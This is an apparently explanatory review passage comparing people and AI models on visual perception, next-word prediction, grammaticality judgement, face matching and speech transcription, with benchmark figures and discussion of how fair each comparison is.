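The models had learned to recognise objects without learning to make simpler visual judgements. On average, they named objects slightly better than people did but were much worse at comparing simple lines and shapes. They could read letters printed side by side but made many more mistakes when the same letters overlapped. This is odd because the visual cortex handles edges and slants before objects, so one might expect a system that fails at edges and slants to fail at objects too.

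Some of the details are less certain. Several of the tests had only five questions. Most of the tests the models did well on asked them to name something, while most of the others asked them to compare pictures, so part of the pattern could come from the kind of question. Different wording might also have improved the models' scores. The models are now several generations old, so the 18 deficits describe the AI of 2024.

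The deficits also may not have been visual. A vision-language model has one part that turns the picture into a representation and another that produces the words. Tangtartharakul and Storrs cite work on open models in which the first part captured the relations between shapes well enough, but the second couldn't use them without more training. That would be like a patient who has a healthy visual cortex but can't report what it represents. *Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry* found the opposite with different tests, including some with hidden text. Retraining the language part didn't help, while retraining the vision part quickly fixed the problem.

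Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025), in *HueManity*, hid pairs of characters in patterns of coloured dots, like those in tests for colour blindness. People read 100% of the pairs of digits and 95.6% of the harder pairs that included letters. The best of nine vision-language models scored 33.6% and 3%. But ResNet-50, a small image network with a much older design, did far better than any of them after training on the task, so the failure came from the type of model and its training, not from neural networks in general.

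### Counting, tracing and space

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a larger, more recent test of basic perception. Its 388 questions, of 22 types, are based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The tasks include tracing a tangled line to its end, spotting the odd one out and matching an object to its shadow. Adults scored 94.1%. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, about 20 points behind six-year-olds in a pilot study.

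Scores varied widely by task. At finding the end of a line, people scored 89.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.2%. At counting blocks in a 3D stack, people scored 100% and no model scored above 20.5%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. On a different line-tracing task, Gemini scored 83.3%, while most other models scored zero. The 388 questions are split among 22 types, about 18 per type on average, so the overall score is more reliable than the scores for individual tasks.

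*KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on ten kinds of task, and found that models with more parameters weren't reliably better.

The tests may have understated the models' ability by requiring answers in words. People solve a maze by drawing a line through it, and few could describe the route. Chen and colleagues let image and video generators draw their answers and saw promising gains on tracing and on finding small differences, although the results were unreliable.

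None of these scores are for the models of December 2026. In a comparison Alibaba Cloud published in early 2026, its own Qwen3.5 scored 52.3% on the BabyVision questions, already ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Related skills have improved since then, some quickly. Zhong (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol 视觉能力暴涨三倍*, reports tests by the computer-vision company Roboflow in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.2 at drawing boxes around objects, up from 13.8 for GPT-5.5, and counted objects with 73% accuracy, up from 64.9%. There is no human score for either task, but a model that miscounts more than a quarter of the time probably still does worse than a careful person.

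The clearest recent result comes from Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a spatial test in which an AI agent draws floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photographs of the interior. On a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586 by October 2026, the same as people. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.544, and models from early in the year, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, rank well below both. Earlier, Wang (2025), in *SITE towards Spatial Intelligence Thorough Evaluation*, found that leading models were behind human experts, most of all in spatial orientation, which includes working out how a scene looks from another position. Making a floor plan requires this skill, but it also takes planning and neat drawing, at which people vary a lot.

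Scale Labs, which ranks AI models on many tests, has a newer test of intuitive visual reasoning about pictures and videos. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 55.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.6%. Current models still fail many visual questions that the testers consider intuitive. Without a human score on the same test, these results don't show whether models do better or worse than people.

On video tests, whether people or models score higher can depend on whether people may rewatch. *PerceptionComp* has 1,114 five-choice questions about 279 busy videos. Each question requires combining information from several moments, such as where somebody was before and after an event. People who watched only once scored 18.97%, no better than guessing, while experts who could rewatch could reach 100%. Versions of Gemini 3 and OpenAI's older o3 scored between 43% and 46%. Allowing rewatching is arguably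 fairer, because a model can refer back to any frame it has received. Under that condition people were well ahead, although these models have since been replaced.

### Do different mistakes matter?

Rajalingham and colleagues had already found that people and networks struggle with different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues measured the mismatch with a statistic called error consistency. Suppose a person and a network each get 95% of pictures right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the pictures, so high agreement by itself means little. Error consistency is

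(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Error consistency is 0 when two sets of mistakes overlap only by chance and 1 when they are identical. If a person and a network were each right on 95% of pictures and agreed on 95% of them, it would be about 0.47. In the 2021 tests, networks with very different designs tended to make the same mistakes as one another, while people made different ones. Training on more pictures reduced the difference on many of the picture sets, though not all.

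A network can be as skilled as a human without making the same mistakes, just as two doctors can be equally good at diagnosis but miss the illness in different patients.

People and networks find different pictures hard, so which side scores higher depends on what the test contains. ImageNet has 118 breeds of dog, and the five labellers would have won by a wider margin if it had fewer dogs and more furniture. If *LAION-C* had contained only its mosaics and glitches, people and networks would have tied. "Human-level" performance is always relative to a set of pictures, and no set so far is a fair sample of what people see in a day.

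### Is labelling most of seeing?

The other common objection is that naming objects is a small part of vision, as L.M.'s case showed. This objection is harder to answer, and results from 2024 support it: vision-language models named objects at least as well as people but failed simple comparisons of lines.

Models can also do well on some vision tests. The network that Bonnen and colleagues tested on 3D shape hadn't been trained on that task, yet it did about as well as people, and ResNet-50 learned to read the dot patterns. Researchers can probably train a network to do well at many of the visual skills they can define. But that would produce a separate network for each skill, whereas the claim about brain regions is usually about a single system, and the visual cortex does all these tasks with the same tissue.

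Some visual puzzles, such as counting blocks or tracing a line for several seconds, require attention, eye movements and working memory, which rely heavily on regions outside the visual cortex. A vision-language model may therefore fail such a puzzle even if its representation is as good as the one in IT cortex, or solve it with a worse representation by reasoning in words for two minutes. The flashed-picture tests come closest to testing the ventral stream alone, and the best networks have outperformed people on them since about 2021.

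| Visual task | Who leads now | How sure the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in clear photographs | Roughly level | Fair. Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people in 2020, and faulty labels now blur the result |
| Naming distorted pictures after one glance | Best networks | Good. Geirhos and colleagues used 17 sets of pictures |
| Naming pictures with mosaics, stickers and similar changes | Best networks, or level | Good for the six distortions in *LAION-C* |
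| Naming household objects from odd angles | Unknown | Networks have improved greatly, but a good human comparison is missing |
| Resisting pictures made to fool the viewer | People | Fairly good, though people are harder to attack |
| Judging 3D shape from several views | Level | Limited to one network and one kind of puzzle |
| Drawing a floor plan from photographs | Level | Limited to one test, in which one model ties with people |
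| Comparing lines, matching shapes, reading overlapping letters | People in 2024 | Good for that year's models, weak for today's |
| Tracing lines and counting blocks | People in early 2026 | Good for the models Chen and colleagues tested, weak for today's |
| Piecing together events in a video | People, if they can rewatch | Fair for older models, weak for today's |

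## Language tests of people and models

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, and they outperform people most clearly at this task. But prediction is only one candidate for what the brain's language network does. Evidence from brain damage and imaging links the network more closely to grammar, and the results of comparing people and models on grammar depend much more on how experimenters ask the question.

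### Guessing the next word

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested how well people and models predict the next token in text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes. Each is a whole word or a piece of one, and the models in the study choose from about 50,000 of them.

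In the first experiment, 60 people read the start of a random page and typed the token they thought most likely to come next. They then saw the right answer and guessed the one after it. Some were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the rest came from a Facebook group. Together they made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same texts. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every participant. The seven people who kept going for roughly five hours still scored only 26% to 32%.

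People were at a disadvantage because they don't normally think of text in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. Some of the narrowing may instead be because the filter often removed rare names, which models know better than people do.

Accuracy counts only the top guess, but a language model gives a probability to every token. Perplexity measures how good those probabilities are. It equals 2 to the power L, where L is the average surprisal, in bits, of the tokens that actually came next:

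L = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / n

If a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. A few confident mistakes can make the score much worse. If the model had given the third word a probability of only 1/1,024, that word's surprisal would be 10 bits and the perplexity would rise to about 20.

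The second experiment estimated people's next-token probabilities from comparisons, because nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities. A player read a passage of up to 120 tokens and saw two candidates for the next token, the true one and one from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. The player then rated how likely the first candidate was to be the true one, choosing from 11 options ranging from 1% to 99%. An answer of 80% meant that the player considered the first candidate four times as likely as the second.

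These ratios reveal the probability of the true token because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. If y is the true token and h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, then

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)]

where the sum covers every possible token, including y. If only three tokens were possible and a player thought each wrong one half as likely as the right one, the sum would be 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so the player would be giving the right token a probability of ½. In practice, Shlegeris and colleagues used about ten suggestions from GPT-2 small for each true token, and corrected for how likely GPT-2 small was to make each suggestion.

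Fifty-four people took part, and those who finished a full set of questions made 1,640 comparisons. They did worse than every model in the test, according to *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the 2022 LessWrong post that first reported the results. Even a toy model with two layers beat them. The published paper concludes that people are consistently worse than models as small as GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large. (Neither experiment describes a test of GPT-2-large, but the second one used smaller versions of GPT-2.)

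The perplexity result is the weaker of the two. It is based on only 120 true tokens and the assumption that all players had the same beliefs about what comes next. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and anyone bad at stating probabilities gets a high perplexity, however well they know the language. But the small number of comparisons makes everyone's perplexity look lower than it is. After further analysis for the paper's reviewers, Fabien Roger, who ran the second experiment, wrote that the original results were "slightly overstated", particularly for GPT-2 small. Roger remained confident that people do much worse than the smallest models used in practice to write text, such as one with 1.6 billion parameters.

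Some older estimates suggested that people were ahead of models. A 2020 presentation put perplexity at about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. But the figure for people came from asking judges how human some sentences sounded, then extending a curve far beyond the weak models used to draw it. Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate is more credible. Shannon had two people guess a biography of Thomas Jefferson letter by letter, and the results correspond to a perplexity between 7 and 60 per token. That range is too wide for a firm comparison with models, and Shannon was trying to estimate the limit for an ideal predictor. In a later study, people bet on the next letter of the same book, which produced a higher estimate, in line with that of Shlegeris and colleagues.

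### Is it a fair match?

Readers of the LessWrong post objected that people had hardly practised. The best human players had trained for years before AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat them, while the most experienced person in the token game had played for a few hours. One reader suggested measuring how much people improve each time they double their practice, then extending the trend. The flat scores of the seven most persistent players suggest that improvement would be slow, but five hours is a short time to learn a skill.

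A more serious objection is that the brain's language areas might make good predictions that the rest of the brain can't access. A model's predictions are scored directly, while a person has to read a screen, notice what seems likely, turn that feeling into a number and click on it. The reader who raised this objection imagined connecting GPT-3 to a robot with a camera and asking it to play the same game with no training. It would fail, but nobody would conclude that GPT-3 was bad at predicting text. On this view, a fair comparison would require both to play the whole game, including using the screen and mouse.

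Others replied that the same complaint would apply to any contest between people and machines. AlphaGo would also have struggled if it had to look at the board and pick up the stones, yet people accept that it is better at Go. This reply works for comparing how useful two systems' predictions are, but not for a claim about a brain region. Such a claim depends on what the region computes, and the mouse V1 example shows that much of a region's information can fail to reach behaviour.

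The same reader also argued that the brain's hidden predictions are probably at least as good as a model's. People were far better than the models of 2022 at writing and mathematics, and if both brains and models acquire such skills by learning to predict, people must be good predictors too. But much of perplexity depends on choices that hardly matter, such as which of two similar words a writer happens to prefer. A brain has little reason to learn these, so it could be much better than GPT-3 at predicting what a speaker means and still have a worse perplexity. GPT-2, for example, predicted tokens better than people did but wrote much less coherently.

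Reading predictions from the brain would avoid the need for a mouse and screen. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) studied nine people who had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. The participants listened to a half-hour podcast and weren't asked to predict anything. Their brain activity carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before it began. When the speaker said something unexpected, activity before the word fitted GPT-2's prediction, and activity after it fitted the word the speaker used. This is good evidence that the brain predicts words even when people aren't asked to predict them. The method doesn't give a probability for each word, so it can't yet show whether the brain or the model predicts better.

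In the same study, 50 other people went through a transcript of the podcast and typed a guess for each of its 5,113 words. The average person got 28% right, almost the same as in the token game. GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, got about 36% right, which beat the average person but only matched the people's most common guesses. (The totals for GPT-2 and the most common guesses come from adding up the shares of words that people, GPT-2 or both got right.) Pooling the answers removes individual slips and odd choices, so it may come closer to what a typical brain predicts, but it also combines what 50 people know, which no single brain can do.

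GPT-2's top guess matched people's top guess for only 49% of the words. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) cites several later studies in which models' predictions also differed from the words people supply.

### Why models predict better

Memorization can't explain a lead this large on ordinary web pages, even if the models were trained on the test pages and can repeat some passages word for word. Shlegeris and colleagues checked for this effect with a different collection of text, part of which the models had been trained on. GPT-Neo-1.3B predicted the right token 54.5% of the time in text from its training data and 54.7% of the time in held-out text.

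Language models also store a huge number of facts that many readers never learned or have forgotten. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ___", which a model will almost always complete with "Tupelo" but many readers cannot. Models also store idioms and stock phrases from every dialect and profession, and they can sometimes memorise a passage after encountering it only a handful of times. In one analysis of reading times, proper names were far more predictable for models than for people, and the difference was larger for bigger models.

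Oh and Linzen's other explanation is short-term memory. A transformer model can retrieve any earlier word in its input, even one from 3,000 words before. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words a probability close to 1, while people predict them much less well.

Good memory also helps within a sentence. People get lost in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" because any of the three nouns could be the subject of each verb. They also tend to accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because the nearby word "table" is singular. Models make fewer of these mistakes. Most readers have trouble with "The old man the boat" because they take "man" for a noun. Models have only mild difficulty with it, perhaps because they can keep several readings open at once.

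Oh and Linzen want models that predict as people do, so that psychologists can use them to study reading. They suggest making the models worse by training them on far less text, rewarding them partly for words close in meaning to the right one, and deleting facts that most readers don't know. To weaken short-term memory, they suggest making earlier words fade or going back to recurrent networks, which compress everything they have read into a summary of fixed size. They also call for new experiments on people, because the evidence for their explanation is "observational and preliminary". Most of it comes from people reading newspaper articles and stories in studies where researchers did not vary how much readers knew or had to remember.

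If Oh and Linzen are right, much of the models' lead has little to do with the language network. Facts about Elvis are stored elsewhere in the brain, and Fedorenko thinks the network works on no more than eight to ten words at a time. People also use other parts of the brain to predict words. In the podcast study, GPT-2's predictions matched people's best when it had about 100 words of context. People saw only ten words on the screen, so they must have been using their memory of the story. A model with few facts and a short memory would therefore be a fairer comparison for the language network than GPT-3 was, and it might well predict less accurately than a person using their whole brain.

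### Choosing the better sentence

Grammar tests leave out most of this extra knowledge, because the two sentences in a pair are about the same thing. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built *BLiMP*, which the BabyLM challenge later adopted, and tested people on it too. Its 67 sets of sentence pairs cover 12 areas of grammar. One pair contrasts "Carlos said that Lori helped him" with "Carlos said that Lori helped himself". Some of the rules are obscure, such as the one that separates "No boy knew fewer than six guys" from "No boy knew at most six guys". A computer program filled in templates written by linguists, so some sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". This shouldn't favour either sentence in a pair, since both are equally odd.

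Twenty American English speakers judged each of five pairs from every set. Individuals chose the sentence the linguists had marked as correct 88.6% of the time, and the majority chose it for 96.4% of the pairs. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, and a simple model that looks only at short runs of words scored 61.2%. GPT-2 did slightly better than individuals on whether "themselves" or "herself" fits the subject (99.6% against 97.5%), but much worse on "island effects", which rule out questions like "Which is John fixing bikes?" (70.6% against 84.9%).

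Individual raters' scores and majority votes give very different targets for a model. The raters earned 25 cents for five judgments, so some of their errors were surely slips that a vote corrects. Others reflect disagreement about what is acceptable. The majority vote is probably the better guide to what a typical language network can do. A model that beats the average rater may just be more careful.

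### Asking for a verdict

BLiMP only compares probabilities, so a model never has to answer a question. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) instead asked two versions of GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, and asked each model about each sentence ten times.

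The models were right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They answered yes to 75% of the questions, and one version of GPT-3 answered yes to 89%. When a sentence was repeated, they changed their answer about a fifth of the time. Dentella and colleagues argued that a person who has learned a rule applies it consistently, so these models had not learned English grammar as people do. Dentella's team also tested 80 native speakers on the same sentences, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that the people didn't show the models' pattern of errors.

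In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that knowing grammar is different from being able to talk about it. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. By this measure, the two versions of GPT-3 got nearly everything right except sentences with one clause nested inside another. One of these begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired" and lacks the verb for what the athlete did with the trophy. People had also done badly on such sentences, judging only 47.1% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

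Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key, which marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as wrong even though 43% of the participants accepted sentences of that kind. Some participants also accepted "themselves" for a single person, as many English speakers do. The higher the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its partner, the more likely people were to accept it, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 for the two versions of GPT-3.

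The wording of the question mattered as well. People had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could answer in any form. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instruction as the people, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but the oldest. Both versions of GPT-3 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people, even by the original answer key.

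In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected that choosing between two sentences is a different task from judging one. People can say that a sentence is wrong without seeing a corrected version. If probability reflects grammar, they argued, there should be some level of surprisal above which sentences are ungrammatical. The best cut-off in Hu and colleagues' data sorted only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same share as the models had got right when asked. The team also found odd scoring decisions, such as counting "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer because it ended in C.

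The cut-off is an unfair test, because a sentence's probability depends on much more than its grammar. Every word adds surprisal. If a typical word adds 8 bits, a correct 25-word sentence totals 200 bits, while a five-word sentence with an error that adds 15 bits totals only 55. No single cut-off could accept the first and reject the second, even with a perfect model of English. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) confirms this problem in real models, in both English and Chinese. The probabilities of the good and bad sentences in a pair rise and fall together, since both depend on what the sentences are about.

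Leivada and colleagues are right that choosing between two sentences is the easier task, and that GPT-3 could not do the harder one, but that failure is weak evidence about the models' grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues that measured models' probabilities for pairs of sentences and also asked the models about the same pairs. In models trained to chat, the probabilities reflected knowledge of grammar that the answers did not, which Song and colleagues call the "inarticulate gap". The language network can't state the rules of grammar either, and a spoken verdict depends on much more than that region, so probabilities are the better measure for comparing models with it.

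### Current models and other languages

GPT-3 is now very old, and newer models choose between sentences very well. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on 348 pairs from BLiMP and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. They compared each model's answers with the majority answer of a group of native speakers, and compared the answers of one, three or five other speakers with the same majority. The models either picked the better sentence of a pair, as people had, or rated each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other.

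| Judge | English, choosing | English, rating | Quebec French, choosing | Quebec French, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | – | 86.2% | – |
| Majority of three people | 91.9% | – | 91.3% | – |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | – | 92.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 82.7% | 90.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 81.2% | 90.4% | 73.5% |

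When choosing between sentences, all three models agreed with the majority more often than a single person did, and in English they also outperformed a panel of five. Their agreement fell sharply when they rated sentences one at a time, so the test method still matters in 2026. There is no human score for rating in these two languages. The ratings probably understate the models' ability, because a five-point scale produces ties and each tie counted as rejecting the pair.

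High overall agreement between models and people can hide a weakness on pairs where speakers disagree with linguists. For 19 of the English pairs, at least half of the speakers didn't choose the sentence that linguists had marked as correct. A single extra person also didn't choose it in 47% of these pairs, compared with only 9% to 20% for the models when choosing. The models may have mostly matched the linguists because their training data contained so much writing about grammar, or because BLiMP's answers have been public since 2019. In French, where there were 112 such pairs, the models differed from the linguists on 38% to 46%, and a single person did on 50%.

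Language models, like image networks, also tend to fail on the same items as one another. Tang and Qu looked at pairs where speakers had supported the expected answer but Gemini's ratings had not. Ten smaller open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on these than on the other pairs that speakers supported. In one Quebec French example, 92% of speakers preferred "copinages" (roughly, favours for friends) to the English borrowing "plugs", but only two of the ten small models did. The gap was 13.4 points when the test was repeated in Dutch.

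People also make more errors when the words are rare. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaces BLiMP's vocabulary with words of different frequency, and models do worse on some kinds of sentence pair as the words get rarer. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On the kinds where models did worse, the speakers' accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with the rarest, and they declined to choose twice as often. At least part of the models' decline therefore comes from the sentences being harder, and comparing models with a fixed human score would hide this.

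*M-GATE* (2026) reports much worse results for models. On its grammar questions, in several languages, most models score no better than chance. But the test uses sentences selected because they had fooled a panel of models, so low scores were almost guaranteed, and without a human score they can't show whether people or models do better. The test does show that some models remain inconsistent, so Dentella and colleagues' criticism of models' consistency has held up better than their criticism of models' accuracy. The gap between a model's best and worst of three runs in the same language was typically 22 percentage points, about twice what chance would produce.

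There is strong evidence that models match people at grammar when choosing between two sentences in English, French and Dutch, which have plenty of text for a model to learn from. The evidence is much weaker for languages with little written text.

### Prediction and grammar without understanding

Neither kind of test requires much understanding. A model can predict "Tupelo" because the word often follows "Elvis Presley was born in", and it can reject "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" without knowing what a casserole is. One reader of the LessWrong post proposed a more demanding test, in which people try to tell whole articles written by a model from those written by people. This would check whether a text makes sense from beginning to end, but a model could at best match people, because human writing sets the standard.

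Direct tests of comprehension have led to another dispute. The full title of *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) states that larger models "still do not comprehend language on a par with humans" and attributes this to a problem with reference, the link between words and things. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) disputes a similar earlier finding. Two people rescored the models' written answers from the earlier study and judged that 25% had received too little credit or the wrong mark. Some of these answers were unexpected but included a sound reason.

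Comparing people and models on a comprehension test reveals little about the language network, because such tests also draw on reasoning, and people with severe aphasia can still reason through puzzles that don't depend on words. The network's contribution is closer to the grammatical knowledge that BLiMP measures. Word prediction results are harder to interpret, because a model's advantage combines knowledge of the language, which the network has, with memory for facts and for words much earlier in the text, which it apparently lacks.

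## Faces, speech and smell

Recognising a face, hearing a word and describing a smell are narrower tasks than seeing or using language, and engineers have built specialised networks for all three. A narrow task should make it easier to compare a network with a brain region, if both receive the same input and people don't rely on much else to do the task.

### Matching strangers' photographs

The fusiform face area is a patch of cortex on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Damage around it can cause face blindness. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a weak current through this part of a patient's brain, and the patient saw his doctor's face turn into a different face. Objects in the room changed much less. The area therefore helps people perceive faces, though they also need other regions to remember whose face they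 are seeing.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compares people with four networks on the same 20 pairs of photographs. Twelve pairs showed one person twice and eight showed two different people. People rated each pair from +3 (strong support for the same person) to −3 (strong support for different people). The networks calculated how similar their representations of the two faces were.

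The study measured accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

| People (number tested) | Median AUC | Network | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners (57) | 0.93 | Second 2017 network | 0.96 |
| Facial reviewers, who make quicker checks for police (30) | 0.87 | First 2017 network | 0.85 |
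| Super-recognisers (13) | 0.83 | 2016 network | 0.76 |
| Fingerprint examiners (53) | 0.76 | 2015 network | 0.68 |
| Students (31) | 0.68 | | |

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The best network scored higher than 73% of the examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers combined, but 35% of the examiners beat it. Its lead over the typical examiner, 0.96 to 0.93, amounts to only about three of the 96 possible comparisons between the twelve same-person pairs and the eight different-person pairs.

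The choice of pictures probably helped the networks. Phillips and colleagues wanted a hard test, so they picked pairs that students, examiners working under a time limit, and algorithms from 2006 had often got wrong. They didn't remove pairs that were easy for the new networks. A later test, reported in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023), avoids some of this problem because its 20 pairs came from an annual exam for forensic examiners, designed to resemble their casework. Ten networks averaged 87.6%, well above the 76.2% average for people with no special skill or training. Examiners averaged 91.0% and super-recognisers 88.0%, too close to the networks' average for the study to tell the three groups apart.

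An examiner's score is a poor measure of the fusiform face area. In the 2018 study, examiners had three months and could use their laboratory's tools to measure and adjust the images. In the later study, they spent an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, while super-recognisers spent 1.1 hours. Towler and colleagues also compared results from a test that limited viewing time. Super-recognisers did much better than students after seeing two faces for two seconds, but examiners did better than students only when they had 30 seconds. Examiners' skill seems to lie in comparing faces slowly, one feature at a time, which takes attention and reasoning as well as face perception.

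Super-recognisers are a better comparison, though part of their advantage may arise before the signal reaches the cortex. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* describes an experiment that tracked which parts of a face people looked at and gave only those parts to a network. The parts super-recognisers looked at were more useful to the network than those typical viewers looked at.

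As with objects, networks and people differ in which pairs of faces they get wrong. Averaging two judges' ratings helps most when they make different mistakes. When Phillips and colleagues averaged one examiner's ratings with the best network's, the median score rose to a perfect 1.0, higher than when they averaged two examiners' ratings.

### The latest official results

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs ongoing tests of face recognition software. Neurotechnology, a company with its own software in the tests, summarizes the results for 451 developers as of 19 October 2026 in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026).

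The software decides that two photographs show the same person when their similarity score passes a threshold. NIST sets this threshold high enough that the software wrongly accepts only a tiny share of pairs of different people, then measures how many true matches it misses.

| Photographs compared | Different people wrongly accepted | True matches missed, best developer | True matches missed, median developer |
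|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border webcam | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border webcam and unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

People are much less accurate on the tests they take. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person gets 10% to 30% of judgments about unfamiliar faces wrong. But the two sets of error rates don't measure the same thing, because NIST compares each face with those of a huge number of other people of the same sex, most of whom look nothing alike, whereas tests for people often pair faces that look similar. Nobody has taken the NIST test, and a person would have to judge hundreds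 of thousands of pairs for an error rate of 1 in 100,000 to be measurable.

Even so, harder pairs are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. The best 2017 network was already far ahead of the students on hard pairs, and face recognition software has kept improving. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (2020), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka describe adding the same 20 pairs to NIST's regular tests. But 20 pairs are too few to distinguish between programs that miss one match in 500.

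### Knowing a familiar face

People mostly recognise faces they know, and they are far better at this than at deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in photos of the same face*, gave people 40 photographs, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities, to sort into one pile per person. British participants, who didn't know either celebrity, typically made seven or eight piles, while nearly all the Dutch participants made two.

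The British participants could see every picture clearly, but they lacked experience of how each face changes with age, lighting, hairstyle and expression. Someone who has seen a face hundreds of times has learned which of its changes to ignore. Matching photos of strangers is harder because one photo gives little idea of how the person will look in the next.

A network's closest equivalent to a familiar face is a person who appears many times in its training pictures. Phillips and colleagues checked that none of the networks had trained on pictures from the collection they used, so the faces were unfamiliar to the networks too. This made the comparison fair, but it didn't test people's main strength, which is recognising faces they know. The networks' lead on unfamiliar faces doesn't show that they would also be better than people at recognising a friend in a blurred photograph.

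Networks can also recognise far more faces than people can. A typical person knows about 5,000, by one estimate. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the best programs searched records of 12 million people and missed the right one about once in 1,000 searches. But the programs recognise each person from one or a few stored pictures, while people know their smaller set of faces very well and connect them with voices, names and shared history. Those connections depend on regions outside the fusiform face area, so testing people with familiar faces would make it even harder to isolate that region's contribution.

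### Speech and the claims of human parity

Auditory cortex is on the upper surface of the temporal lobe. The inner ear splits sound into frequencies, and the first auditory area keeps them in order from low to high. Areas around it respond to more complex sounds, including speech. Recognising a sentence also draws on the language network, because listeners use the surrounding words to work out a word they didn't hear properly.

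Engineers usually score speech recognisers by word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. A system that transcribes "the cat sat down" as "the cat sat on town" has replaced one word and added another, so its error rate is 2/4, or 50%.

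In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched humans at transcribing recorded telephone calls. On calls between strangers about a set topic, its error rate was 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. On calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

In 2017, IBM researchers tested human transcription again, using several transcribers and an extra round of checking. Their best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on calls between strangers and 6.8% on calls between friends, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's own system. The gap on calls between friends showed that the 2016 claim had depended heavily on hurried transcribers. The IBM team also noted that 36 of the 40 speakers in the calls between strangers appeared in the training data. Microsoft reduced its error rate on those calls to 5.1% later that year.

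### Listening through noise

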